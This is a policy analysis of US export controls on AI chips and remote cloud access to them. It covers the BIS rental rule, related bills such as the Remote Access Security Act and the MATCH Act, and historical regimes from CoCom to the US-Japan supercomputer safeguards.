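The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in South-East Asia, because they can bring in chips without waiting for BIS while local competitors have to apply. The control on rentals still applies to them, so an American company with a data centre in Johor would need a licence to rent 400 B200s there to a firm in Shanghai.

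The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Commerce could therefore add a country without consulting the State Department, which manages relations with that country.

BIS will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export control system. Foreign companies that take part in evasion could be put on the Entity List or temporarily banned from receiving American exports. Import restrictions could affect trade unrelated to data centres. For a country such as Malaysia, which sells a lot of electronics to American buyers, they could cost far more than the country earns in rent from Chinese tenants.

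### Chips that Chinese companies design themselves

A Chinese company that cannot rent Nvidia chips might design its own and order them from a factory in a third country. American rules already make this difficult. Factories that produce advanced logic chips, and companies that package them, must presume that the chips are controlled AI chips for data centres unless the designer has approved or authorised status or the presumption can be overcome in another permitted way.

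The new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a place that needs a licence for AI chips. BIS says it wants to oversee companies that use advanced factories in third countries. The rule may mean more checks for chip designers in Singapore and Malaysia, including those with no link to China, before a factory in Taiwan accepts their orders.

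### What lawyers dispute

The sharpest disagreement is over rentals that took place before the rule. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Morrison Foerster contests BIS's claims about earlier deployments, and Wiley Rein reads the old law as permitting them.

Providers have some evidence on their side in the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 and in BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* of 31 May 2026. In the guidance, BIS confirmed the headquarters-based control and said that "bona fide" data centre operators who otherwise complied with the regulations did not have to stop using their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice". This assurance was narrow and did not mention rentals, but an operator who read it in June 2026 had little reason to think that BIS regarded its existing business as illegal.

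Civil penalties under the 2018 Act can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a violation involving $100 million of servers could bring a penalty of $200 million.

Lawyers also have to work out how much the rule changes BIS's earlier position that cloud computing is a service. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule considerably narrows the exception for cloud computing but does not entirely overturn that position. A Chinese company that rents 100 H100s, or any number of ordinary processors, still seems to be buying a service that the export regulations do not cover.

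BIS's authority for the remote access rule depends on the 2018 Act, which lets the government control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. The rule stays close to this wording by controlling the chips. Its legal basis is strongest when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre that already has a Chinese tenant. It is weaker when the chips arrived years ago without conditions and the only change is that a different customer logs in. BIS can argue that the chips have a new end use, which the law counts as a transfer. An operator could answer that it bought the chips to rent them out, is still doing so, and remains their only user in the legal sense.

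A court might not settle this quickly. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to challenge federal rules as arbitrary or badly explained. A challenger would have to rely largely on constitutional claims or on the argument that BIS exceeded the powers Congress gave it, so the wording of the statute matters more than usual.

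### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would change that wording in the 2018 Act so that the government could control remote access to an item as well as its export, reexport or transfer. The Congressional Research Service's summary describes remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection such as the internet, to an item under American jurisdiction. The government could then control the rental of a chip whether or not the rental counts as a transfer.

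Members introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 7 April 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to the bill tracker The Lobby. The House used a fast procedure that leaders usually reserve for bills with wide support, because it requires a two-thirds majority.

Senators had introduced their own version on 17 December 2025, sponsored by Republicans Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. The sponsors argued that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access" (Senator McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). A provider challenging the remote access rule could quote that statement, although the sponsors might reply that they only wanted to clarify an existing power.

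Both versions went to the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. The Senate received the House bill on 13 January, and no later action on it had been recorded as of June 2026.

The bill still matters even though BIS has acted without it, and the doubt about old chips is only one reason. The remote access rule does not close the gap that the Carnegie Endowment described in May. A Chinese company can apparently still rent chips in a data centre in Virginia, because no export takes place. The bill would cover that data centre too, because its definition depends on whether the item is under American jurisdiction and the user is foreign. BIS could also use the bill to control remote access to listed items other than AI chips, such as specialised software that a customer runs on someone else's server.

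A statute would also last longer than an interim rule. The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule four months after the Biden administration issued it, without enforcing it, and a later administration could drop the remote access rule just as quickly. But the bill would give BIS a power without requiring the agency to use it. Even if the Senate passes the bill, BIS would decide which chips to cover, which customers to restrict and how much computing they may rent without a licence.

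## What do earlier export control regimes show about joint control of computers?

Export control regimes have worked best when only a few countries made the controlled item and those countries agreed on whom to keep it from. Most regimes coordinated sales but not what buyers did with the goods afterwards. The main exception is a 1984 arrangement between the United States and Japan that limited who could run programs on an exported supercomputer, including over a network. It restricted supply fairly well, but American officials eventually stopped checking how buyers used the machines, and faster chips kept overtaking the speed thresholds.

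### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

Western countries used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began in 1949 and met in Paris, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. By the end it had 17 members: the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and Australia. No treaty bound them, but they agreed on three lists, covering weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use industrial goods, which each member applied through its own law.

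CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous. If a French company wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland, the French government had to ask the committee for an exception, and a single objection could stop the sale. For less sensitive goods, a member could approve the sale itself and inform the others. No regime in force today can block a member's exports, a power that McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, count among CoCom's defining features.

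The United States also pressured its allies. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end all American military, economic and financial aid to any country that let controlled technology reach the Soviet bloc, according to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*. Western Europe was then receiving a great deal of this aid. The countries that host data centres today depend much less on American aid, so Washington threatens their trade and chip supplies instead.

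The Toshiba-Kongsberg case exposed CoCom's weak enforcement. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, sold the Soviet Union computer-guided milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the electronic controllers. Toshiba Machine's export papers described a simpler machine that CoCom allowed. The committee had no inspectors, and the Japanese trade ministry accepted the papers without verifying them. A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom about it in 1985, but the ministry at first accepted the company's denials. The case became a public scandal only in 1987.

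Congress later barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from the American market for three years. Japan moved to improve its controls after the Toshiba Machine case, according to one National Academies study. According to another, the trade ministry gained authority to restrict exports for international security as well as economic reasons. A cloud rental contract could hide who the customer is, much as Toshiba Machine's papers hid which machine it was exporting. Unanimous agreement among the governments meeting in Paris did not help when the exporter's national authority failed to look closely.

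CoCom's effect is hard to measure. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that its impact became apparent after the Eastern bloc collapsed, when outsiders could confirm how poor the bloc's technology was. The poor technology is consistent with effective controls, but there were other reasons for a centrally planned economy to fall behind in computing. CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to target.

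### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and kept their existing restrictions in the meantime, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Western governments were then trying to remove obstacles to Russia's trade in high technology, and Russia joined the successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, at its founding. The arrangement now has 42 members, including Russia but not China, and is not directed at any particular country.

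Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on the control lists by consensus, but each decides whether to approve its own exporters' licence applications. They report transfers of dual-use goods every six months, and licence refusals for items on a more sensitive list within 60 days. If Germany refuses to sell a listed computer to a buyer, Italy may still sell one, which diplomats call an undercut. Italy is supposed to notify the other members, but they cannot stop the sale. GAO, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, has warned that a buyer refused by one country can turn to another with weaker controls.

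Consensus also lets any member keep a new item off the lists. According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on arms and conflict, a Russian veto stopped several additions, but members could still make small updates. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) confirms that the lists changed that year, so Just Security goes too far in describing Russia as vetoing updates since 2022. A growing number of states and the European Union have responded to the veto by controlling the blocked items under their own laws.

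WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports that the United States and its allies were examining a "Wassenaar minus one", in which the regime would continue without Russia. American and European officials had discussed the idea in January of that year. Russia was still a member in 2026. In July 2026 the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, reported that the war in Ukraine had continued to affect the wider system of arms control and non-proliferation.

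Even without Russia, Wassenaar would not be ready to coordinate controls on rented chips. None of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 is a member. The regime's purpose is also a poor fit. Wolf points out that the dual-use system rested on the assumption that officials could usually tell civilian from military applications, and that it was not designed for broad strategic competition. The same rented cluster could train a chatbot one month and do military work the next.

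### The other three regimes

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, are also voluntary. All three have a no-undercut rule, under which a member should consult any other member that has recently refused a sale before approving it.

| Regime | Members | Decision rule | May a member sell what another has refused? | Inspection |
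|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (1949–1994) | 17 | Unanimity, for both lists and exceptions | Not if the item needed the committee's approval | None by the committee |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | 42, including Russia but not China | Consensus on lists; national decisions on licences | Yes, but it should notify the others | None |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) | 48, including Russia and China | Consensus on rules; national decisions on licences | Only after consulting the member that refused | International inspectors check nuclear sites in most buyer countries |
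| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | 35, including Russia but not China | Consensus on rules; national decisions on licences | Only after consulting the member that refused | None by the regime |
| Australia Group (1985) | 42 countries and the EU, without Russia or China | Consensus on rules; national decisions on licences | Only after consulting the member that refused | None by the group |

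Only the nuclear regime makes sales depend on regular international inspection. Since 1992 its members have generally agreed to supply reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all their nuclear activities. The five recognised nuclear powers are exempt. The condition was still open to dispute, as when Russia defended a sale of reactors to India by pointing to a 1988 agreement that predated the rule. Russia's atomic energy ministry conceded, however, that the technology was newer than the agreement had promised.

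A no-undercut rule works only if members know about one another's refusals. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002) examined all four current regimes. One of its main findings, according to a summary by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, was that some members did not share complete and timely information about the licences they approved or refused. Cloud rental would make this problem worse, because a customer turned away in Johor could sign with a provider in Batam the same day. Still, *GAO Says Multilateral Export Control Regimes Too Weak*, by Boese, reports that experts told GAO the regimes had set standards and kept dangerous goods from some governments. GAO thought the regimes' impact was difficult to measure.

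### The supercomputer arrangement with Japan

In the early 1980s only the United States and Japan made supercomputers. The Reagan administration decided in March 1984 to seek a joint policy with Japan, and the two governments reached an arrangement that year. It supplemented CoCom by covering sales to countries outside the Soviet bloc. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of declassified papers, describes a secret regime that by August 1985 also included West Germany.

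The officials who designed the controls worried about remote use because they saw little point in keeping a supercomputer out of the Soviet Union if Soviet scientists could run military programs on one elsewhere. Exporters therefore had to attach a "no access" clause to foreign sales, which barred citizens of CoCom's target countries, including China, from using the machine. Japan also applied the policy at home, and by August 1985 it had refused about three dozen visa applications on these grounds.

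The United States had no such rule for its own machines. Excluding those at the Defense Department, the world had 109 American-made supercomputers, 65 of them in the United States. Two private owners leased time to any customer. Scientists from the targeted countries had already used American supercomputers for hundreds of hours, and some officials thought that was enough for significant military work.

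William Schneider, an under secretary of state, called a meeting on 12 August 1985 to decide what to do. Most agencies supported a strict ban on access to government machines, but the Energy Department and the White House science office wanted more evidence of the threat. For universities and companies, the options ranged from a complete ban to supervised access for harmless research. The participants postponed that decision until officials had consulted universities. They also sent back a proposal to secure remote terminals because the National Science Foundation said there were too many of them.

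Schneider's staff warned that easy access in the United States would make it impossible to keep full restrictions on foreign sales. The US government has a similar problem now, because the remote access rule does not seem to cover data centres in the United States.

### A Cray in Delhi

India's attempt to buy American supercomputers tested the safeguards in a country that was neither an ally nor an enemy. India wanted the machines, made by Cray, to forecast the monsoon, but some Americans feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. Negotiators were deadlocked for a year before they tentatively agreed in December 1986 on safeguards for a $15 million machine (Christian Science Monitor, *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*). The two governments signed an agreement in October 1987, after India had settled for a less powerful model than it first requested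 (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*).

The safeguards did restrict use. According to an account in Geospatial World, a gatekeeper appointed by the United States watched who entered the weather centre and what they ran. India's space agency needed computing time to process radar images, each of which took 12 to 18 hours on its own mainframe, but the gatekeeper's presence effectively kept it from using the Cray. Indian newspapers also complained that "American highhandedness" had kept aeronautical engineers off the machine. Cray officials cited those reports as evidence that the safeguards worked, according to *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), a page on a website about Cray's history.

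The space agency then looked at two computers that Indian institutions had developed. This is the counterproductive effect Wolf warns about, though on a small scale. In 1998 American officials still thought India's best-known series of home-built machines ran at only about 2,000 million operations per second, and the machines used American processors.

### What a safeguard plan required

In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed to consult each other before exporting a supercomputer to any country that posed a security or proliferation concern, according to the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991). They also hoped to bring in European countries that were starting to make supercomputers. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* listed the conditions for such sales, which included constant monitoring, inspection of programs and limits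 on who could use the machine.

The fullest description is in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), issued by the agency that later became BIS. It contains more than 30 possible safeguards, from which officials chose the ones to put in each licence. The buyer signed a plan that accepted them, and the buyer's government certified it. Under the strictest version:

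- Security staff vetted every user. A committee that included at least one employee of the exporter approved all accounts.
- Users first wrote and tested a program in a restricted mode. Staff then certified that it matched the approved purpose, and users could not alter it afterwards without approval.
- The machine logged each job and recorded a statistical profile of how the program ran. Staff could stop a job and inspect its output.
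- Each licence set a limit on monthly processor time, and requests above the limit needed American permission.
- An independent consultant, approved by both governments and paid by the buyer, audited the machine every quarter. American officials or the exporter could also inspect it at short notice.

Terminals outside the computer centre generally needed separate permission. An approved terminal had to use a dedicated line, and security staff had to verify the user before each connection. The terminal could use only a small share of the computer's power. A separate processor received data from outside so that staff could examine it first. By 1996 the nationality ban applied only to citizens of countries that the US government classed as supporters of terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea. These citizens could not receive passwords, and nobody could run work on their behalf.

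Two of these provisions would be relevant to cloud rental. The limit on processor time measured how much work a user did, unlike the speed threshold in the remote access rule. The ban on doing work for a barred user resembled the later control on computing supplied "to or for" a Chinese company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later shortened the standard plan but kept the restriction on remote use. *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* defines "computational access" as the ability to "create, load, or execute a program", which covered a scientist who uploaded code but not a bank clerk who entered a payment into an approved program. Buyers had to keep two years of usage records, and remote computational access required BIS's permission. BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, archived in 2004, required licence applicants to say where any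 remote users were and what they would be able to do.

The regulations still required safeguard plans in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile. BIS mentioned this kind of condition on hardware in its 2009 letter on cloud computing. Record-keeping would be easier now because cloud providers already keep accounts and usage logs for their own purposes. Inspecting programs would be much harder, because thousands of customers may share a data centre and many would refuse to show their code to a foreign government.

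### Who checked the machines

By 1998 American officials were making little use of these powers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Commerce Department relied largely on exporters to monitor buyers. Commerce officials said they might once have reviewed computer logs but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring.

Officials visited some computers after delivery, but they had no special training in computers and could confirm only that a machine was in the right place. Laboratory experts told GAO that a user could easily conceal what the machine was doing. An expert could find out by examining its internal data, but this would be costly and intrusive.

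China refused American inspections until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them. Britain, Germany and France also refused, but did the checks themselves and sent Washington the results. That seems a more promising model for host countries that object to foreign inspectors, provided their own officials have the skills and legal power to examine usage records.

Some buyers also got computers without the required licences. IBM's East European and Asian subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegally supplying 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move the machines to a civilian computing centre. A Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence. Exporters were supposed to report the final users of their machines, but GAO found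 that some had listed resellers instead. A cloud company that knows only its immediate customer would also be unable to identify the final user if that customer resold access.

The control on supply worked better. Two of Japan's three main manufacturers told GAO that they had sold nothing to countries such as China and Russia, although a German company had made several sales. GAO concluded that those countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 million operations per second abroad without restrictions. American subsidiaries dominated foreign sales, and Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to the American ones. However, foreign officials said they did not enforce American re-export rules on American computers that had arrived without a licence. Governments that host American chips today would have the same choice about whether to enforce such rules.

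### The thresholds that chips overtook

Regulators measured the speed of these computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The 1991 statement defined a supercomputer as anything above 195 MTOPS. From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1 included Western Europe and Japan, and Tier 4 consisted of the countries it accused of supporting terrorism. Most of South-East Asia was in Tier 2, while Vietnam was in Tier 3 with China, Russia and India.

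| Date | Threshold in MTOPS | What it governed |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users; 7,000 for civilians | Licences for Tier 3 |
| Announced July 1999 | 6,500 for military users; 12,300 for civilians | Licences for Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Licences for Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Licences for Tier 3 |
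| January 2002 | 190,000 | Licences for Tier 3 |

The last two increases appear in the Federal Register (2001) and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in 11 years, although its scope also changed. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Many therefore exceeded the 1996 limit for civilian buyers in China.

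Each increase in the shared threshold required negotiation with Japan. In 1993 Washington decided to raise it to 2,000, but Tokyo protested and accepted only 1,500. The Bureau of Export Administration adopted the lower figure in *Computers* (1994) but stated that the United States still wanted the higher one. The State Department later proposed ending the arrangement unless Japan accepted a suitable level, according to a memo quoted in *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*, an article by the Wisconsin Project, which opposed looser controls. The United States had proposed the arrangement but was now pressing to relax it, and potential partners might remember that when Washington asks them to give up rental income.

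Raising a threshold could also remove the safeguards on machines that buyers already had. Under the 1994 rule, foreign buyers no longer had to follow their licence conditions once computers as fast as theirs could be exported without an individual licence. The 1996 change removed safeguards for new buyers too. A committee of American officials had opposed the sale of a computer to a secret military site in Israel that inspectors could not enter. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that the committee's objection no longer applied because machines below 7,000 MTOPS no longer needed a security plan.

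The Commerce Department approved 395 computer export licences in the 1995 fiscal year but only 42 in 1997. The administration had relied on a Stanford University study, which argued that governments could no longer control computers below certain speeds. The study considered the machines' power, size and price, how easily owners could upgrade them, how many had been sold and whether resellers handled them. It suggested that tracking might become difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. GAO objected that the study offered no evidence for its conclusion. By the study's criteria, millions of AI chips would be very hard to track individually, though the large data centres that house them are much easier to find.

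GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system ineffective because it covered single machines, while anyone could link many slower ones. Engineers had built clusters from ordinary parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold of August 2000. American laboratory officials cautioned that such clusters were harder to run than to build, since operators had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer maker's software did automatically. The remote access rule avoids the problem of linked machines by setting its threshold for aggregate computing power.

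The measure itself became outdated, and Wassenaar's members replaced it in December 2005 with one based on 64-bit calculations, which matter most in scientific work. BIS explained in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that the old formula treated clusters of cheap processors too much like specialised supercomputers. It also counted calculations on short numbers, which could overstate a machine's scientific capability by up to a factor of two. AI developers now rely heavily on short numbers, so TPP has to include calculations on them. A joint control would need a procedure for changing the measure as well as the threshold.

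The United States is now less willing to raise its thresholds. In the 1990s it tried to stay a few generations ahead and allowed sales of what was becoming widely available. Wolf quotes Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, rejecting that approach in September 2022 and arguing that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. But consumer products are already reaching the new limits. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers released in October 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, above the 4,800 threshold for the strictest category of AI chips.

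## How have smaller groups of countries coordinated controls since 2022?

Since 2022 the United States has coordinated many of its new export controls with smaller groups of countries, partly because Russia can block additions to the Wassenaar lists. It often requires licenses for goods made abroad, then exempts countries that adopt similar rules. More than 30 governments matched its controls on Russia, and by December 2024 a newer exemption covered 14 partners with matching controls on quantum and chip technology. But these groups have been better at aligning their laws than at stopping the trade. Russia kept buying Western electronics through countries outside the coalition, and China stockpiled Dutch chip-making machines before the Netherlands restricted them.

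### The coalition against Russia

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS announced that a wide range of electronics, computers and aircraft parts would need a licence to be sent to Russia. It also created two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, one for Russia as a whole and one for its military, which extended the licence requirement to many foreign-made goods.

BIS exempted exports from 32 countries that had adopted or promised similar controls: Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the members of the European Union. A German manufacturer that used American design software therefore had to deal only with the German authorities.

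South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, so its electronics companies would have to apply to Washington for licences. Its government promised equivalent controls, and the United States added the country to the list in early March. This is probably the clearest case of the exemption influencing a government. Most of the other partners had strong reasons of their own to act against Russia, so the coalition is weak evidence that an exemption would persuade a country that felt no threat.

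The partners also had to agree on which goods mattered most, so the United States, the European Union, Japan and Britain drew up a Common High Priority List, based on parts that investigators had found in Russian missiles and drones. By February 2024 it had 50 entries in four tiers, with integrated circuits at the top. Each entry is a six-digit international customs code, so a customs officer in Turkey or a bank in Dubai can look for these goods without knowing the American classification system. This method would not work for remote access, because nothing passes through customs when a data centre rents computing power to a new customer.

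*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), by the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics, estimated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of priority goods between January and October 2023, only 10% less than before the invasion. Imports of a broader group of critical components fell by 29%. Companies headquartered in coalition countries had made more than 40% of the priority goods. Many of these companies manufacture in Asia, and their products reached Russia largely through sellers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, none of which had joined the coalition.

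Russia did have to pay more for controlled goods. Economists at the Bank of Finland calculated that China's export prices for these goods rose by 87% for Russia between 2021 and 2024, and by 9% for other countries. The controls therefore acted more like a tax than a ban. A well-funded AI developer might be willing to pay a similar mark-up on rented chips.

### Chip-making equipment

The United States restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China on 7 October 2022 without first getting its allies to agree. American companies lead in several kinds of equipment, but Japanese companies compete with them. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, which uses light to print a chip's pattern on a silicon wafer. The Netherlands had already kept ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China, so the dispute was mainly about the next best kind, immersion deep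 ultraviolet machines.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an informal understanding in January 2023 and did not publish its terms. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. Dutch controls on newer immersion lithography machines followed in September, although ASML could use licences it already had until the end of the year. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as the target.

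The Dutch controls did not at first cover two older immersion models. The United States began to restrict them in October 2023, but only for certain advanced Chinese factories. The Netherlands did not require its own licence for them until September 2024, about 20 months after the January 2023 understanding. According to Just Security, Chinese companies rushed to stockpile older machines in the meantime.

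ASML's quarterly results give a rough idea of how much they bought:

| Quarter | China's share of ASML's machine sales | Change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 8% | Three governments reach an understanding |
| Q2 2023 | 24% | Netherlands publishes its controls |
| Q3 2023 | 46% | Japanese and Dutch controls take effect |
| Q4 2023 | 39% | United States restricts two older models for some factories |
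| Q1 2024 | 49% | ASML's remaining licences for newer models have ended |
| Q2 2024 | 49% | None |
| Q3 2024 | 47% | Netherlands requires licences for the two older models |
| Q4 2024 | 27% | None until December |

Not all of this was stockpiling. ASML said it was filling old Chinese orders it had been too busy to meet, and weak demand elsewhere also raised China's share. The figures include simpler machines that none of the three governments planned to restrict. Still, the timing fits Just Security's account, and buyers had plenty of warning.

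Older machines can make more advanced chips than their specifications suggest if a factory prints a layer of the chip in several passes, each adding lines between the previous ones. Chinese factories have used this technique, called multi-patterning, to make more advanced chips, although it is slow and wastes more of them.

The three countries' controls also differed in scope. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, complains that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. It also argues that named Chinese companies can easily use front companies to avoid restrictions, and it wants bans that cover all of China.

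In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made chip equipment. It again offered an exemption, which covered Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries but not Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea or Taiwan. Japanese and Dutch companies therefore stayed under their own governments' licensing, but a toolmaker with a factory in Singapore could need a US license.

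### An exemption for matching controls

In September 2024 BIS turned this kind of exemption into a standing arrangement. Its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) introduced controls on quantum computers, advanced chip equipment and machines that print metal parts, requiring a licence for almost every destination, including close allies. The same rule created License Exception Implemented Export Controls, which removes that requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls. The law firm summary *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor Additive Manufacturing and Quantum Computing Items*, published on Mondaq, calls this "a new plurilateral control regime".

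In December 2024, for example, an American company could use the exception to send a quantum computer to a laboratory in Finland, because Finland had matched the American control. The laboratory could later send the machine on to Norway, which had also qualified, because the exception also covers trade among eligible countries. Sending it to Singapore would still require an American licence.

A country qualifies for License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) item by item. Japan was eligible for quantum computers but not for the cooling systems that many of them need, while Germany was eligible for both but not for metal printers. BIS keeps the list in a table, *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), which it can update as governments pass new rules. The first version listed eight countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, France,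 Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain. Denmark and Finland joined on 17 September, Norway on 1 November, and the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia on 2 December.

| Item | Eligible partners, 6 September 2024 | Eligible partners, 2 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | 7 | 14 |
| Certain etching machines for chips | 8 | 14 |
| Technology for the newest type of transistor | 7 | 13 |
| Cooling systems for quantum devices | 3 | 6 |
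| Masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography | 2 | 5 |
| Metal printers | 2 | 5 |

The number of partners nearly doubled in three months, but the exemption may not have been the main reason. When BIS announced the rule, it said several countries had already adopted or announced such controls and it expected others to follow. It also gave most Wassenaar members more time by delaying the quantum controls for them by 60 days. The table lists which governments have matching rules, but doesn't show whether Chinese buyers got fewer machines as a result.

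None of the 14 partners was in South-East Asia, and the table did not include AI chips. Malaysia could not have used this exception to obtain Nvidia chips without a licence, however closely it copied American law. The November 2026 licence for five countries has an exemption, but it depends on whether the company receiving the chips is American, not on the host country's controls. A host government that wanted the same exemption for its local cloud companies would have to negotiate for it.

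### The STRIDE Act and the MATCH Act

Congress has considered two approaches to aligning allies' controls on chip-making technology. One, the House's *STRIDE Act* (2025), which Republican Bill Huizenga introduced that November, would make the State Department responsible for coordination. The department would seek common controls on chip-making equipment, design software, repairs and materials such as photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography. It would also seek joint enforcement and information sharing about buyers, and would report to Congress every 90 days. None of the bill's six objectives mentions remote access.

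As introduced, the bill also had penalties. If the Secretary of State decided a country was doing too little, the Secretary would explain the shortcomings and ask the Commerce Department to convene a review board within 21 days. The Secretary would then recommend how to apply the foreign direct product rule to that country's products, and which of its companies or research institutes to put on the Entity List. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 22 April 2026. Legilist's *STRIDE Act* lists the vote as 44 to 0.

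The committee advanced the MATCH Act the same day. Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued that China could not make its own advanced chips without American and allied tools, and probably would not be able to "for years to come" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). The MATCH Act allows the United States to lift its controls on an ally's products once that ally has matched them. This is a more definite reward than the STRIDE Act offers, although Just Security describes the STRIDE Act as the carrot and the MATCH Act as the stick.

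The June 2026 version, in the House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sets out a timetable:

- Officials would immediately begin talks with allies that make critical chip equipment. Within 90 days, they would identify the equipment and Chinese factories to restrict.
- After 240 days, they would either certify that every such ally had adequate controls or give Congress a list of those that did not. The Commerce Secretary could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days.
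- The United States would then extend its own controls to equipment from the countries on the list. It could do so even if the equipment contained only a tiny amount of controlled American content.
- If an ally later adopted the required controls, officials could lift the American ones. If it then weakened its controls, they would have to restore the American ones within 60 days of finding this out.

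Allies could use controls that differ from the American rules but have "the same practical effect", which would suit countries whose laws do not allow them to single out China. The bill's countrywide ban would let foreign-owned factories already operating in China keep receiving equipment. All these provisions would expire after five years.

The timetable is a response to the delay in controlling the Dutch machines. Even with the extension, allies would have 300 days to act, about half the time between the January 2023 understanding and the last Dutch controls. But Chinese companies would know from a published deadline how long they had to buy. Because of this risk, the bill would require officials who granted an extension to explain to Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling.

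By December 2026 the MATCH Act was much closer to becoming law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that it was one of three export control bills in the House's final version of the annual defence bill. The others were the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The STRIDE Act was not included. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the House could vote as early as the week of 8 December.

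Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act. The act would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can currently buy. He also said the defence bill would order the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips. If it does, the licensing would rest on a statute as well as the November rule.

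The Dutch government has campaigned against the MATCH Act. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left for Washington on 9 December to lobby Congress, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing agreements, and said that Europe must decide its own economic future. Other European countries support the Dutch position. The research firm Morningstar estimated the bill could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China, or 15% to 21% of its total 2025 sales. But it thought demand was strong enough for ASML to sell most of those machines elsewhere, so the objection to American jurisdiction may be harder to resolve than the lost revenue.

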